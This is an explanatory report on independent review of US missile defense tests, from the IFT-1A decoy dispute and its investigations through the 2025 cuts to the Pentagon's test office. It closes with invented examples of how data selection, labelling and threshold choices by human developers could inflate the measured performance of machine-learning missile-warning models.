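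random error with 1,000 runs = 0.1 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.003

random error with 200 runs = 0.1 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.007

Both errors are much smaller than the 0.3 gap between the warhead and the balloon. But if TRW's model had the warhead's surface wrong and every simulated ratio came out 0.15 too high, the average would also be about 0.15 too high, whether it came from 200 runs or a million. To find that error, POET would have needed a different model or measurements from another flight.

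A member of POET defended using the contractors' data, arguing that Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data. That was a sensible limit for a short study of her charges. But the criminal investigators were disputing both the choice of flight data and the changed predictions, and POET accepted the contractors' account of the predictions without checking it. GAO concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

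POET's report also read more favorably than its contents justified. It summed up the software as well designed and working properly, which Godfrey called generous given the weaknesses listed in the next few paragraphs. It also did not mention the sensor's cooling and power supply faults. The POET team replied that the classified report was meant for only about ten people, and that those involved in the test already knew about the faults. Godfrey agreed on both points but still thought the report should have discussed the faults. Despite the small intended readership, the Justice Department relied on the report when deciding whether to join the lawsuit.

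### Why the Justice Department stayed out

Justice officials told GAO that they had relied mainly on the Nichols and POET studies and had also considered the views of two Army offices. The Army Space and Missile Defense Command, which had awarded the kill vehicle contracts, wrote in February 1999 that it did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims, citing Nichols and POET. The Army Legal Services Agency sent a letter recommending against joining the suit. Its attorney had read neither study, and officials there said the Command's letter had probably influenced theirs.

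The Justice Department therefore had four pieces of advice, but all four took their technical case from the same two studies. The program's support contractor did one study and the program's standing advisers did the other, and neither study started from the raw flight data.

The Legal Services Agency based the recommendation in its letter on conversations with the investigators and on Schwartz's own wishes. But the lead investigator said his team had never recommended dropping the case, and Justice officials agreed that Schwartz had always wanted them to take it up. She told GAO she had once said that if Justice wasn't going to help her, it shouldn't hinder her, and she thought someone might have misunderstood. Agency officials couldn't remember why they had written what they did. They were handling several hundred cases at the time, so carelessness seems more likely than a plot. In any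 case, Justice gave the Command's letter more weight.

The Command also argued that under a research contract that reimburses costs, a company is legally required only to give its "best efforts". TRW could therefore have been entitled to its money even if its software had failed completely, so the department's refusal to join the suit is weak evidence that TRW's claim about the flight was true.

The criminal investigators had the advantage over Nichols and POET of working outside the missile defense program. They belonged to the Pentagon inspector general's office, and Justice had brought them in. But the lead investigator was a lawyer with little scientific background. He relied primarily on Schwartz for technical advice, although another TRW scientist and an Army scientist also helped. Schwartz stood to gain financially if the suit succeeded.

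Godfrey criticized this arrangement and recommended that such investigators get knowledgeable and disinterested help in future. His criticism seems fair, because an investigator who relies on the accuser can't easily tell which accusations are weak. The same objection applies to Nichols and the Army Command, who had their own interest in the program. Still, the investigators' questions did some good by helping to bring about the April 1998 addendum.

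The Defense Criminal Investigative Service closed its case in August 1999 without charges, though its lead investigator still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software. The service then recommended a second independent panel to check POET's report and review 11 technical reports by Schwartz and two other engineers. Lieutenant General Kadish, who ran the missile defense organization, rejected the proposal in January 2001, saying that the matter had been studied enough. None of the studies by then had reported a run of TRW's software on the raw data from the flight.

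### What Congress asked and what it learned

The FBI led a joint investigation with the Defense Criminal Investigative Service that ended in early 2001. The FBI called Postol's claim of altered data unfounded. It saw the question of whether the system could tell warheads from decoys as a dispute among scientists, and said Postol's attempt to treat it as a crime had no basis in fact. This was a reasonable position for a police agency, but it didn't settle whether TRW's result was correct. Godfrey, who read the FBI's reports, doesn't mention any new analysis of the flight data.

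The FBI and GAO also looked into a complaint that the Pentagon had classified parts of Postol's letter to silence him. Both found that officials had followed the rules. According to the FBI, the letter contained secret material, though Postol had believed it was unclassified.

GAO, which published two reports in February 2002, was the most formally independent reviewer because it answered to Congress and not to the Pentagon. It also hired its own sensor experts. But it couldn't rerun TRW's software, so it could say what the contractors had reported and when, but not whether they were right. GAO wrote that there had been "no independent verification" of the claim that the objects had shown distinguishable features and that the software had used those features to find the mock warhead.

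Some press coverage made GAO sound harsher than it was. Government Executive, citing a New York Times story, reported that GAO had called TRW's results "highly misleading". GAO actually criticized vague words such as "excellent".

Ghoshroy thought GAO's reports were far too lenient. In December 2005 he complained to Berman that GAO had suppressed evidence that the contractors made false statements about the test's success and manipulated data to skew the results. Godfrey records that GAO strongly denied this and offered other explanations for the discrepancies Ghoshroy listed.

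Ghoshroy's complaint about the question GAO answered is more persuasive than the charge of suppression. According to Ghoshroy, Berman had asked whether TRW or anyone else had falsified or covered up data. GAO's published report instead addresses whether Boeing and TRW disclosed the key results and limitations. A contractor that announces a success its data don't support could still pass a test of disclosure by explaining the problems months later. Ghoshroy blamed GAO's lawyers for the change and said they were worried about Schwartz's pending lawsuit.

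The charge of suppression is harder to reconcile with what GAO printed. The report's appendices describe the sensor's faults, the unused signals and the rising decoy, and critics have drawn on those pages ever since. Ghoshroy replied that few people read appendices, and that the opening pages left readers thinking nothing much was wrong. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but it doesn't show that GAO hid the evidence. His position was also awkward because he had agreed to the report before it came out, though he said he had felt he had little choice.

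### Six questions from MIT

Universities handle charges of research misconduct in two stages. A short inquiry determines whether the charges have enough substance to justify a full investigation, which then decides the case. In early 2002 MIT's provost asked Edward Crawley, the head of the aeronautics department, to conduct the inquiry into the POET report. MIT was in a sense examining itself, since it managed the laboratory and employed both the accuser and the two accused authors.

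Crawley had access to the classified report, and his first draft recommended against an investigation. Postol objected in three letters and two more interviews. In one letter he warned that MIT's administrators and Crawley himself might become partners in a cover-up. Crawley then changed his mind. His report of October 2002 listed six open issues:

- why POET had said nothing about the condition of the sensor
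- why it had analyzed only 17 seconds of data
- why it disagreed with the criminal investigators about the shifting predictions and the apparent restart, and seemed to contradict itself on how robust the software was
- whether its Kalman filter results were right
- how the authors had interpreted their instructions
- how anyone had reconciled POET's account with GAO's

An inquiry only has to decide whether serious questions remain, and these were serious, so Crawley did not necessarily give way to pressure. Godfrey later agreed that POET should have discussed the sensor, could have used 7 more seconds of data and had judged the software too favorably.

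MIT told the Missile Defense Agency in February 2003 that it intended to investigate and asked for the classified documents. The agency refused on national security grounds. In 2004 Kadish, the agency's director, called Postol's charges an attempt to misuse the academic process by "repackaging and resurrecting" claims that others had already found baseless. The agency's predecessor had commissioned the POET study, so agency officials were deciding whether outsiders could examine work that their own organization had ordered and defended. The impasse lasted until late 2005, when MIT's president and Kenneth Krieg, a senior Pentagon official, agreed that the Pentagon would investigate instead.

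### What Godfrey could settle

Krieg appointed Brendan Godfrey, a physicist who directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and reserved the final ruling for himself. The Air Force, which employed Godfrey, also sponsored Lincoln Laboratory. Godfrey's adviser was Norman Augustine, a retired industry executive who had served on MIT's board and worked with several of the organizations involved. Augustine disclosed these ties, and Pentagon lawyers cleared him. He wrote in the report's foreword that missile defense is a narrow field with a single customer, so anyone who knows it well has probably worked in it.

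He was probably right, which is a good reason to rely more on the data and the ability to rerun an analysis than on finding perfectly neutral people. If several groups with different interests can repeat a calculation from the raw data and get the same answer, their employers matter much less.

Godfrey had better access than any earlier outside reviewer. Augustine asked without warning to see one author's secret files and a classified storage vault at Lincoln Laboratory, and staff opened both at once. But the investigators could not compel testimony, and one person declined to talk to them. They also did not interview Schwartz, who had made the original accusation, because she was still involved in legal proceedings.

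They did not repeat the disputed calculation either. Air Force scientists checked the quality of the raw data, and a specialist in Kalman filters reran some of POET's work and reproduced one of its graphs. But the filter had played no part in ranking the objects. In Godfrey's view, repeating TRW's simulations was "far beyond the scope" of the investigation.

Godfrey's main conclusion was only that the POET scientists and the managers of Lincoln Laboratory had not committed research misconduct. Federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it excludes honest error. The investigation's terms did not cover alleged misconduct by Boeing and TRW, but Godfrey did consider the related charges that the contractors had improperly manipulated the predictions and the flight data, and found that the evidence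 did not support those charges. That counts in TRW's favor, but it doesn't confirm that the software worked.

Postol had told MIT's inquiry that the issue was whether the two authors' findings were accurate, and that he was not accusing them of misconduct. The procedure that followed was designed to judge conduct, so it could clear the authors without determining whether their findings were accurate.

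Godfrey found some official claims overly broad, including one by Kadish. In June 2000, Kadish told a congressional subcommittee that IFT-1A and the later test of Raytheon's sensor had shown "a robustness in discrimination capability" beyond the threat the system had to handle. Seventeen months earlier, POET had reported to Kadish's organization that TRW's software was fragile. Godfrey did not examine Raytheon's test, which might have justified part of the statement.

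### The price of secrecy and delay

GAO asked for key documents on September 14, 2000, including the Nichols evaluations and POET's response to Postol, which were central to its review. The program office delivered them almost four months later, on January 9, 2001. GAO complained that the slow release had significantly delayed its work. The wait took up about a fifth of the review, which lasted about 18 months.

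MIT's questions took much longer to answer. Godfrey was appointed more than three years after Crawley's report, and the answers took another year. By then one key participant had died, others had retired or lost their security clearances, and memories had faded. Godfrey found that the Pentagon had broken the federal requirement to investigate within a reasonable time. Godfrey also faulted MIT for starting its inquiry without clear written allegations and failing to keep drafts confidential.

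Some of the secrecy was justified, because anyone who knew exactly which features the software used, and how much they differed between a warhead and a balloon, could more easily design a better decoy. Postol argued that investigators could have done their work using public information. Godfrey disagreed, saying it would be unjust to judge the people who wrote a classified report without reading it.

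But secrecy also made the accusations worse. If Postol had seen POET's graphs uncensored, he might have dropped his claim about the missing oscillation in 2000 and concentrated on his stronger charges. The accused researchers couldn't defend themselves properly in public because much of their evidence was classified, and no report cleared them until 2007.

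## The Pentagon's independent test office, then and now

Most outside reviews of the 1984 and 1997 tests began with an accusation. GAO examined the Homing Overlay Experiment ten years after the hit, and Nira Schwartz's lawsuit prompted most of the reviews of IFT-1A. Investigators who start that late have to rely on the records that survive, and they tend to answer only the questions in the complaint. An office that routinely reviews tests can read the plan before the flight, ask for a harder decoy and record the test's limits before anyone has staked a reputation on the result. The Pentagon has had such an office, DOT&E, since 1983.

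### What the office can and cannot compel

Congress created DOT&E after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Other accounts mention the Bradley armored vehicle, but that scandal seems to have led to a later expansion of the office's powers. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that Congress added live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* names Senator David Pryor as one of the chairmen of a bipartisan caucus that was pressing for military reform in those years. Pryor later asked GAO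 to investigate the 1984 test.

The president appoints the test office's director, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, bypassing the armed services and the program managers. In 1997, by contrast, the Army office that judged Boeing's test report was also responsible for Boeing's contract.

The office's main formal power is over test plans, which major programs must by law submit for its approval. Defense News describes these as programs expected to cost more than $525 million to develop (in 2020 dollars) or $3 billion to buy. The office must also report on test results before a weapon goes into full production. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that it approved 87 individual test plans that year, often with conditions.

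But the armed services and the Missile Defense Agency run the tests themselves, and DOT&E can't cancel a weapon, order a redesign or make anyone fund a harder test. In December 2024 DOT&E disapproved the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency kept testing in fiscal 2025. It got money to replace an aging ship that collects flight data, which addressed one of DOT&E's main objections. But it stopped funding a planned digital simulation of the whole missile defense system in fiscal 2024 and hasn't resumed, although DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system without it. DOT&E also lacks access to the Army data it needs to assess how Patriot has performed.

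Nor does the office see most tests in person. Of the 22 missile defense events it lists for fiscal 2025, its staff observed five.

Much of DOT&E's influence therefore comes from publicity. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Joe Biden, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that when DOT&E publishes its annual report, "the press picks it up, Congress pays attention to it," and the services have a reason to fix what the office criticizes.

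### Philip Coyle's report of August 2000

The office's best-known intervention in missile defense came in August 2000, when President Bill Clinton was about to decide whether to start deploying the national system. Philip Coyle, the office's director, sent the Pentagon's leaders an assessment. By then, only three intercept attempts had taken place, and two had failed.

Coyle credited the program with real progress but did not think the tests supported a decision to deploy. Success against the conspicuous large balloon was little evidence that the system could handle harder decoys, and the flights repeated nearly the same geometry. Coyle recommended testing with other trajectories, several targets at once, tumbling warheads and decoys that looked more like the warhead.

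He also said that for the system to be ready for deployment, soldiers would have to be able to operate it at any hour and in any weather, against realistic countermeasures, possibly without knowing in advance what objects were coming or from where. In his view, nobody had yet shown that this was feasible.

On September 1, 2000, Clinton left the decision to the next president, saying he didn't have enough confidence in the technology or the effectiveness of the whole system. He also had diplomatic reasons, including Russian opposition, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to Coyle's report. But the report gave him a Pentagon assessment from outside the program.

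Congress had more trouble getting the full report. Coyle testified to a House subcommittee a week after Clinton's announcement, and Representative John Tierney asked for it. The Pentagon handed the report over at the end of May 2001, after repeated requests, and Tierney made it public. In 2004 Tierney and Representative Henry Waxman protested that the Pentagon had retroactively classified material from it.

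Coyle's report shows the value of routine review, because it identified the tests' main weakness within a year of the first intercept, without a whistleblower. But such a review has little power to force changes, and the program kept using easy decoys and postponed testing with a tumbling warhead.

### Looser rules and secret decoys

Two decisions in 2002 weakened outside scrutiny of missile defense. The first came in January, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency from the existing organization and excused it from much of the Pentagon's usual process for setting requirements and approving each stage of development. DOT&E calls these exemptions "nonstandard acquisition authorities" that let the agency deploy new capability as soon as the technology allowed.

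The official reason for the change was speed, since North Korea was developing long-range missiles and the ordinary process could take well over a decade. Critics in Congress, including Senators Carl Levin and Jack Reed, objected that without fixed requirements they had nothing to measure the program against. The change also weakened the legal check before full production, because the Pentagon could put interceptors into silos while the system was still formally in development, without waiting for a completed operational test. DOT&E kept reviewing the tests and reporting on them, but deployment no longer depended on its verdict.

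The second decision, in the spring, was to classify details of the targets and decoys in the ground-based system's flight tests. The agency said the tests would become more demanding and that publishing the details would help an enemy design countermeasures. Coyle, by then out of office, replied that the tests were still too simple to teach an enemy much. Others suspected that the secrecy would mainly hide how easy the decoys were to identify.

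A description of a decoy that fooled the kill vehicle would be valuable to an attacker, so the agency had to start protecting such information before it flew one. But the argument for secrecy was weak for decoys like the large balloon, whose size and brightness outsiders already knew. DOT&E could still see the classified details, but the public became more dependent on its summary, which for the ground-based system has shrunk to two words, "simple countermeasures". If the office loses the capacity to check what those words cover, nobody without access to the classified details can do it instead.

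### The cuts of May 2025

In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end all contractor support within days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the cuts would return the office to the role Congress intended and place more trust in the services. In November, Hegseth said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

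There is a serious case for a smaller office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who considered DOT&E's work valuable, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was also burdensome, that its scope had grown over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense. Delays in fielding a weapon can also lead to deaths. But the Pentagon has not released its review, so outsiders can't tell which functions it judged redundant or why it considered 30 the right number.

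Several unnamed sources, however, told Defense News that the cuts were partly a reaction to DOT&E's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's signature defense project. Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, had told senior leaders in a memo that he would add the program to the oversight list, because its size seemed to require it. Officials feared delay and extra cost, and took the matter to the White House. One source said the office heard that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

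If that account is right, the cuts are a clear case of program pressure on the reviewer instead of the test. The timing fits, and O'Toole's memo is a specific detail that can be checked. But the sources were anonymous, and they also described long-standing friction between the office and the services. Hegseth publicly justified the cuts on grounds of efficiency. The link to Golden Dome remains an allegation, and GAO later reviewed the effects of the cuts without reaching a conclusion about the motive.

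### Reconciling the numbers

Published figures for the cuts differ because they count different people.

| Who is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, civilian and military (Defense News) | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorized civilian posts (Military Times, from GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Staff plus 100 to 200 contractors (from Air & Space Forces Magazine's figures) | 194–294 | 46 | 76–84% |

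The 46 consists of 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior executive. Of the 126 civilian posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. That is still more than the 94 people in total in the early reports, and no published explanation accounts for the gap. GAO's figures are probably better, since it worked from the office's own records.

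The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the office's civilian posts by unit, but its figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, which is 37 short of the total. Some of the missing posts may have belonged to directorates that the office abolished. The later figures are more reliable, and they show 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the posts it lost.

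The number of programs under oversight also varies by source, but the list shrank by more than a third by any of these counts. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports that the office dropped 94 of 251 programs, leaving 157. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counts 152 left, but only for operational testing. DOT&E itself gives 173 at the end of September 2025, including programs that it oversees only for live-fire testing, and it also merged some entries. GAO compares that 173 with 265 a year earlier, a fall of 92.

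The way the office disclosed the change also caused a dispute. On August 5, 2025, Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had put in charge of the office, sent Warren a list of 251 programs. Two days later, a shorter list dated July 31 appeared on the office's website. Warren and Norcross suspected that Quade's answer was "purposely inaccurate". The office had just lost most of its staff, so it could also have attached the wrong file by mistake.

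### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO found that the reorganization had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the programs still on its list. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a rough calculation supports their account of the workload. Before the cuts, the office had about two programs per authorized civilian post (265 ÷ 126). With 173 programs, it would have had almost six per post at the low point of 30 and nearly four after the recovery to 45. These ratios exclude the contractors, who had done much of the technical analysis.

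Expertise is harder to measure than staff numbers. Military Times reports that the office abolished the directorate that covered missile defense, space and networked systems. The office also set up new space and cyber units and staffed them faster than most others. According to GAO, the space and strategic warfare area fell from 14 posts to three, then recovered to nine, so missile defense still has some reviewers. The office also lost its deputy-level senior executives, whose rank had given them standing with the officials who buy weapons.

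The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, keeps the central store of test data. When its contract stopped, the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months, a problem largely separate from the cuts in headcount. They also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work. Much of the evidence about decoys is classified, so missile defense reviewers can do little without a secure room.

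GAO identified a risk but did not name a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. The office's record for fiscal 2025 shows no sign that it became lenient. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it judged four effective, or 36 percent, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. But eight months of that year came before the cuts, and 11 systems is a small sample. The office's staff observed three of the 14 missile defense test events through May 2025 and two of the eight after that, so the reorganization did not cause the low attendance.

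### A new director and missing reports

Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. At her confirmation hearing, according to POGO, she declined to commit to honoring congressional requests to oversee particular programs. She has since told GAO of plans to restore some supervisory posts, though at a lower rank than before.

Congress has pushed back, so far with modest results. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Appropriators also asked for a report within 60 days on the effects of the reorganization, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that lawmakers consider whether to make overseeing rapid-development programs an explicit legal duty of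 the office. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs, and its staff feared that the services could use this faster route to avoid testing requirements.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was "to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO. That argument is weaker than the one for classifying decoys in 2002, because the reports were already unclassified and any foreign government that wanted them could have copied them years ago. POGO argues that the removal appears to break laws that require an unclassified report and require it to be posted online. In mid-August, anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files. Even so, removing the links makes the reports less visible, and the office depends on publicity.

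### Who will check Golden Dome

The plan to oversee Golden Dome had become vaguer by August 2025. Quade wrote to Warren that DOT&E would work with others "to determine the appropriate level of oversight". Only holders of a Pentagon access card can see the current oversight list, so outsiders can't easily check what level of oversight Golden Dome receives.

The Missile Defense Agency both integrates and tests the shield, according to Collins in *Written Statement*, the agency's testimony to a House committee. The agency is therefore reporting on its own work, although its knowledge of the system makes it a natural choice to run the tests.

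One of Golden Dome's first two large tests took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026. Contractors came to watch, DefenseScoop reports. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year and said the office wanted to learn where the system fails. That is the right aim for early tests, but it is unclear whether the public will hear about the failures. In August, DefenseScoop warned that further tests depended on funding for fiscal 2027. By November, the program was still operating on the previous year's money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

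### The warning systems on the dropped list

Some of the programs that DOT&E dropped are warning systems. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), in an earlier letter that Norcross also signed, names four:

- Enterprise Space-Based Missile Warning
- an upgrade to the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect missile launches
- the Upgraded Early Warning Radar, the type used at the five large radar sites
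- the second batch of the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture, a network of satellites for tracking missiles and relaying data

The last of these would carry data for command and control, but none of the four is mainly a command-and-control program. The letter gives only examples, so it doesn't show whether others were on the list. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 still has chapters on the military's global command-and-control system and the Space Force's, but that doesn't prove that oversight continued afterwards.

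A program that leaves the list may still be reviewed independently. GAO found that programs came off for several reasons, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers with other entries, and decisions that oversight was no longer needed. The published sources don't show which of these reasons applied to each of the four warning programs. The radars may still get some attention as part of the missile defense system, which has its own chapter in the annual report. The satellite upgrade also has a chapter, and DOT&E approved its operational test plan during the year.

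In spring 2025, the Space Force's training and readiness command ran a simulated test of the upgraded radar at Clear, Alaska. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test, and a few months later it took the radar program off its oversight list. This reduced oversight may matter for nuclear warning models because the radar's task of classifying objects is close to what they would do.

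## How the same faults would enter a warning model

The public knows little about machine learning in missile warning. DOT&E calls the upgrade to the radar at Clear "Advanced Object Classification", a name that suggests machine learning, but its public report doesn't describe how the software works. Contractors and the Space Force have revealed a little more about other systems.

### What is known about machine learning in missile warning

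The clearest public statement that missile-warning software uses AI comes from SciTec, a company promoting software it developed. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted this software for processing data from its missile-warning satellites. The software belongs to a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), and the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado was its first user. SciTec (2025) announced that the software had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and could detect "stealthier threats sooner".

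Space Systems Command, which buys such systems for the Space Force, also announced the delivery. It mentioned better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster threat detection, but not machine learning. The two accounts are compatible, because "throughout the stack" could mean anything from filtering noise out of an image to deciding whether a point of light is a missile. These uses carry different risks, since a classifier's mistakes show up as wrong answers, while a noise filter can erase a dim launch before an analyst sees it.

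FORGE is also moving closer to the nuclear mission. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article for the Space Force, that FORGE already processes data from the current infrared warning satellites and an older series first launched in the 1970s. Officials plan to add newer satellites and, later, the large early-warning radars. By early 2027 FORGE is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission Sodders calls "no-fail".

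These satellites have presumably recorded many real launches, which would make good training data. But Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages the ground system, told Sodders that the older technology produced less data and that people had to sort through it "to get to the truth". Medeiros added that data sorted in the past might contain traces useful for other missions. If developers train a model on an archive like this, the training data will reflect sorting decisions that other people made for another purpose.

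Even less is public about discrimination. Lockheed Martin's marketing article *From Earth to Orbit* says that the Next Generation Interceptor, which isn't yet in service, "aims to adopt continuous-learning capabilities" and could refine its guidance using flight and sensor data.

None of these sources reports which real launches the developers used, how much of their data was synthetic, or how well any model scored in testing. SciTec won its contracts through a 12-month prototype competition and a nine-month "fly-off" between companies. A competition can be a very good test if the government runs every entry on the same hidden data, but it can also encourage companies to show only their best results. Neither announcement explains how the government scored the entries. There is no public evidence that anyone has distorted the data for these systems. But developers build most detection models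 in roughly the same way, so we can still work out where distortion could enter.

### From a recording to a score

A hypothetical program is building a model to spot missile launches in infrared satellite images. Nobody on the team wants to deceive anyone, but the program faces a funding review in six months.

The team starts by collecting recordings. An engineer discards those with gaps and those from days when the sensor was too warm, so the remaining data are selected. The engineer may also have removed many of the dimmest launches, since a launch seen faintly through cloud looks a lot like a bad recording. A reviewer who opened the archive would find excellent data and no sign that anything was missing. The reviewer would need the satellite's log of everything it had recorded to notice the selection.

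Next, someone has to label each scene as containing a launch or not. The easiest method is to copy the alerts of the existing warning system. But any launch the old system missed then gets the label "no launch", and the new model learns to miss launches like it. The archive also credits the old system with a correct decision when it actually missed a launch, which has the same effect as a faked outcome even though nobody lied. It would be deliberate falsification if an analyst knew about the missed launch and kept the label anyway. In both cases a reviewer would see labels that match the alerts perfectly, but a radar track or a foreign government's announcement of the launch could expose the error.

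The team has few recordings of long-range missiles rising through thick cloud and none of a mass attack, so it simulates them. It bases the simulation on recordings of launches in clear weather and makes the plumes slightly too bright, so the simulated missiles are easier to detect than real ones. As in the example of the heated 1984 target, a reviewer who compared the simulation with those recordings would find a match. To check the simulation fairly, the reviewer would need recordings of launches that its builders had never seen.

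After training, the model misses eight launches in the test data. The engineers study these, simulate several hundred launches like them, retrain the model and report its new score on the same test. TRW did something similar when it changed the model behind its reference data after IFT-1A. Retraining this way is sensible engineering, but the test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar launches. The engineers might also train the model twenty times from different random starting points and keep the best version. The reviewer receives only one model and one score, and would have to ask for the log of training runs to learn about the other nineteen.

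The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the team must choose the threshold above which that number triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more dim launches but causes more false alarms. Suppose that in the test data the three most misleading empty scenes score 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86, while the faintest launch scores 0.88. A threshold of 0.87 gives a perfect result, but the team knew to choose it only because it had seen those four scores. The next misleading scene might score 0.89 and cause a false alarm. Choosing the threshold this way is another adjustment made after the result, and a reviewer could detect it if the files showed that the team had set the threshold after running the test.

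For the final test, the team uses single launches because its simulator can't yet handle a salvo. The report accurately lists every condition tested, so a reviewer would notice that salvos are missing only by comparing that list with one written by someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule.

Each of these decisions might raise the score by only a point or two. Different people make them, often months apart, so perhaps nobody in the program knows their combined effect.

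### Why a shared flaw leaves the score high

Developers commonly divide one collection of examples at random, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. They can then tell whether the model has merely memorized its training examples, but not whether the whole collection is flawed, because the random division puts the same flaw in both the training and test examples.

Suppose empty scenes have a brightness of about 5 units and simulated launches about 10, so the model learns to raise an alarm above 7.5. But the simulation makes plumes too bright, and real launches through cloud have a brightness of about 7. The launches in the test data are also simulated, and all are well above 7.5, so the model gets a perfect score. In service it would miss most launches through cloud.

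Running more simulations would not correct a fault in the model that produces them, just as it would not have corrected any fault in the model behind TRW's reference data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which governs simulations used in operational testing, therefore requires estimates of constant errors as well as random ones.

Testing on real data can expose the problem. *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) describes detection models trained partly or wholly on synthetic satellite images and tested on real ones. The synthetic images often improved detection, especially when combined with some real images. This result is encouraging for warning models, and it is believable because the test images did not come from the simulation.

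Developers of warning models can do the same with foreign test launches, but they have no recordings of a nuclear attack. Detectors in neighboring fields are easier to test. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) also concerns a detector that looks for heat, but researchers can check a drone detector by flying a real drone past it.

### Leaving out fifty hard launches

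In the first invented example, a test set contains 950 easy launches and 50 hard ones, which might be dim missiles rising through cloud. The model detects 99 percent of the easy launches and 60 percent of the hard ones, which on average is 940.5 easy launches and 30 hard ones.

| What the score covers | Calculation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 launches | (940.5 + 30) ÷ 1,000 | 97% |
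| The 950 easy launches only | 940.5 ÷ 950 | 99% |
| An attack in which half the launches are hard | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% | 79.5% |

Dropping the hard launches raises the score from 97 to 99 percent, which could easily pass for a normal improvement between versions. If an enemy launched 100 missiles, half of them hard to detect, the model would miss about 20, while someone relying on the 99 percent figure would expect it to miss one.

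The model would still warn of such an attack, since it would detect about 80 missiles. But it would underestimate the attack's size, which leaders also need to know. A small attack using only missiles that are hard to detect would be more dangerous. The model might also miss several missiles at once, because those of the same type launched under the same cloud would be hard to detect for the same reason.

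Even the honestly calculated 97 percent figure depends on hard launches making up 5 percent of the total, and an enemy decides the real proportion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly notes that technical scores for military AI may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Reporting the two detection rates separately would be more useful than any average.

Even then, 50 hard launches are too few for a precise estimate. If the model detects 30 of them, its true detection rate for such launches could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 percent. A program could therefore report everything honestly and still not know how well its model detects the launches that matter most.

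### Hiding half the false alarms

The second invented example concerns sun glint, sunlight reflected from clouds or water that can look like the heat of a missile. Glint is the usual explanation for a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Suppose a model processes 100,000 ordinary scenes and 100 scenes with strong glint each day. It mistakes one in a million of the ordinary scenes for a launch, and one in a thousand of the glint scenes.

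false alarms from ordinary scenes = 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a day

false alarms from glint scenes = 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 a day

The model will raise a false alarm about once every five days. Glint causes half of these false alarms, though it appears in about 0.1 percent of the scenes. If an engineer removes the glint scenes from the test data as spoiled images, the predicted rate falls to one false alarm every ten days.

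If the engineer also removes these scenes from the training data, the model never learns what glint looks like, and its real error rate on glint could be much higher than one in a thousand. The test result would not change, because the test no longer contains any glint.

A small random sample wouldn't reveal the problem either. A sample of 10,000 scenes would include about ten with glint, and the chance that any of them caused a false alarm would be about 1 percent. Testers would need about 3,000 glint scenes without a single false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate on glint is below one in a thousand. At 100 glint scenes a day, they would have to save every one for a month, but a team trying to reduce its storage costs would probably delete those scenes first.

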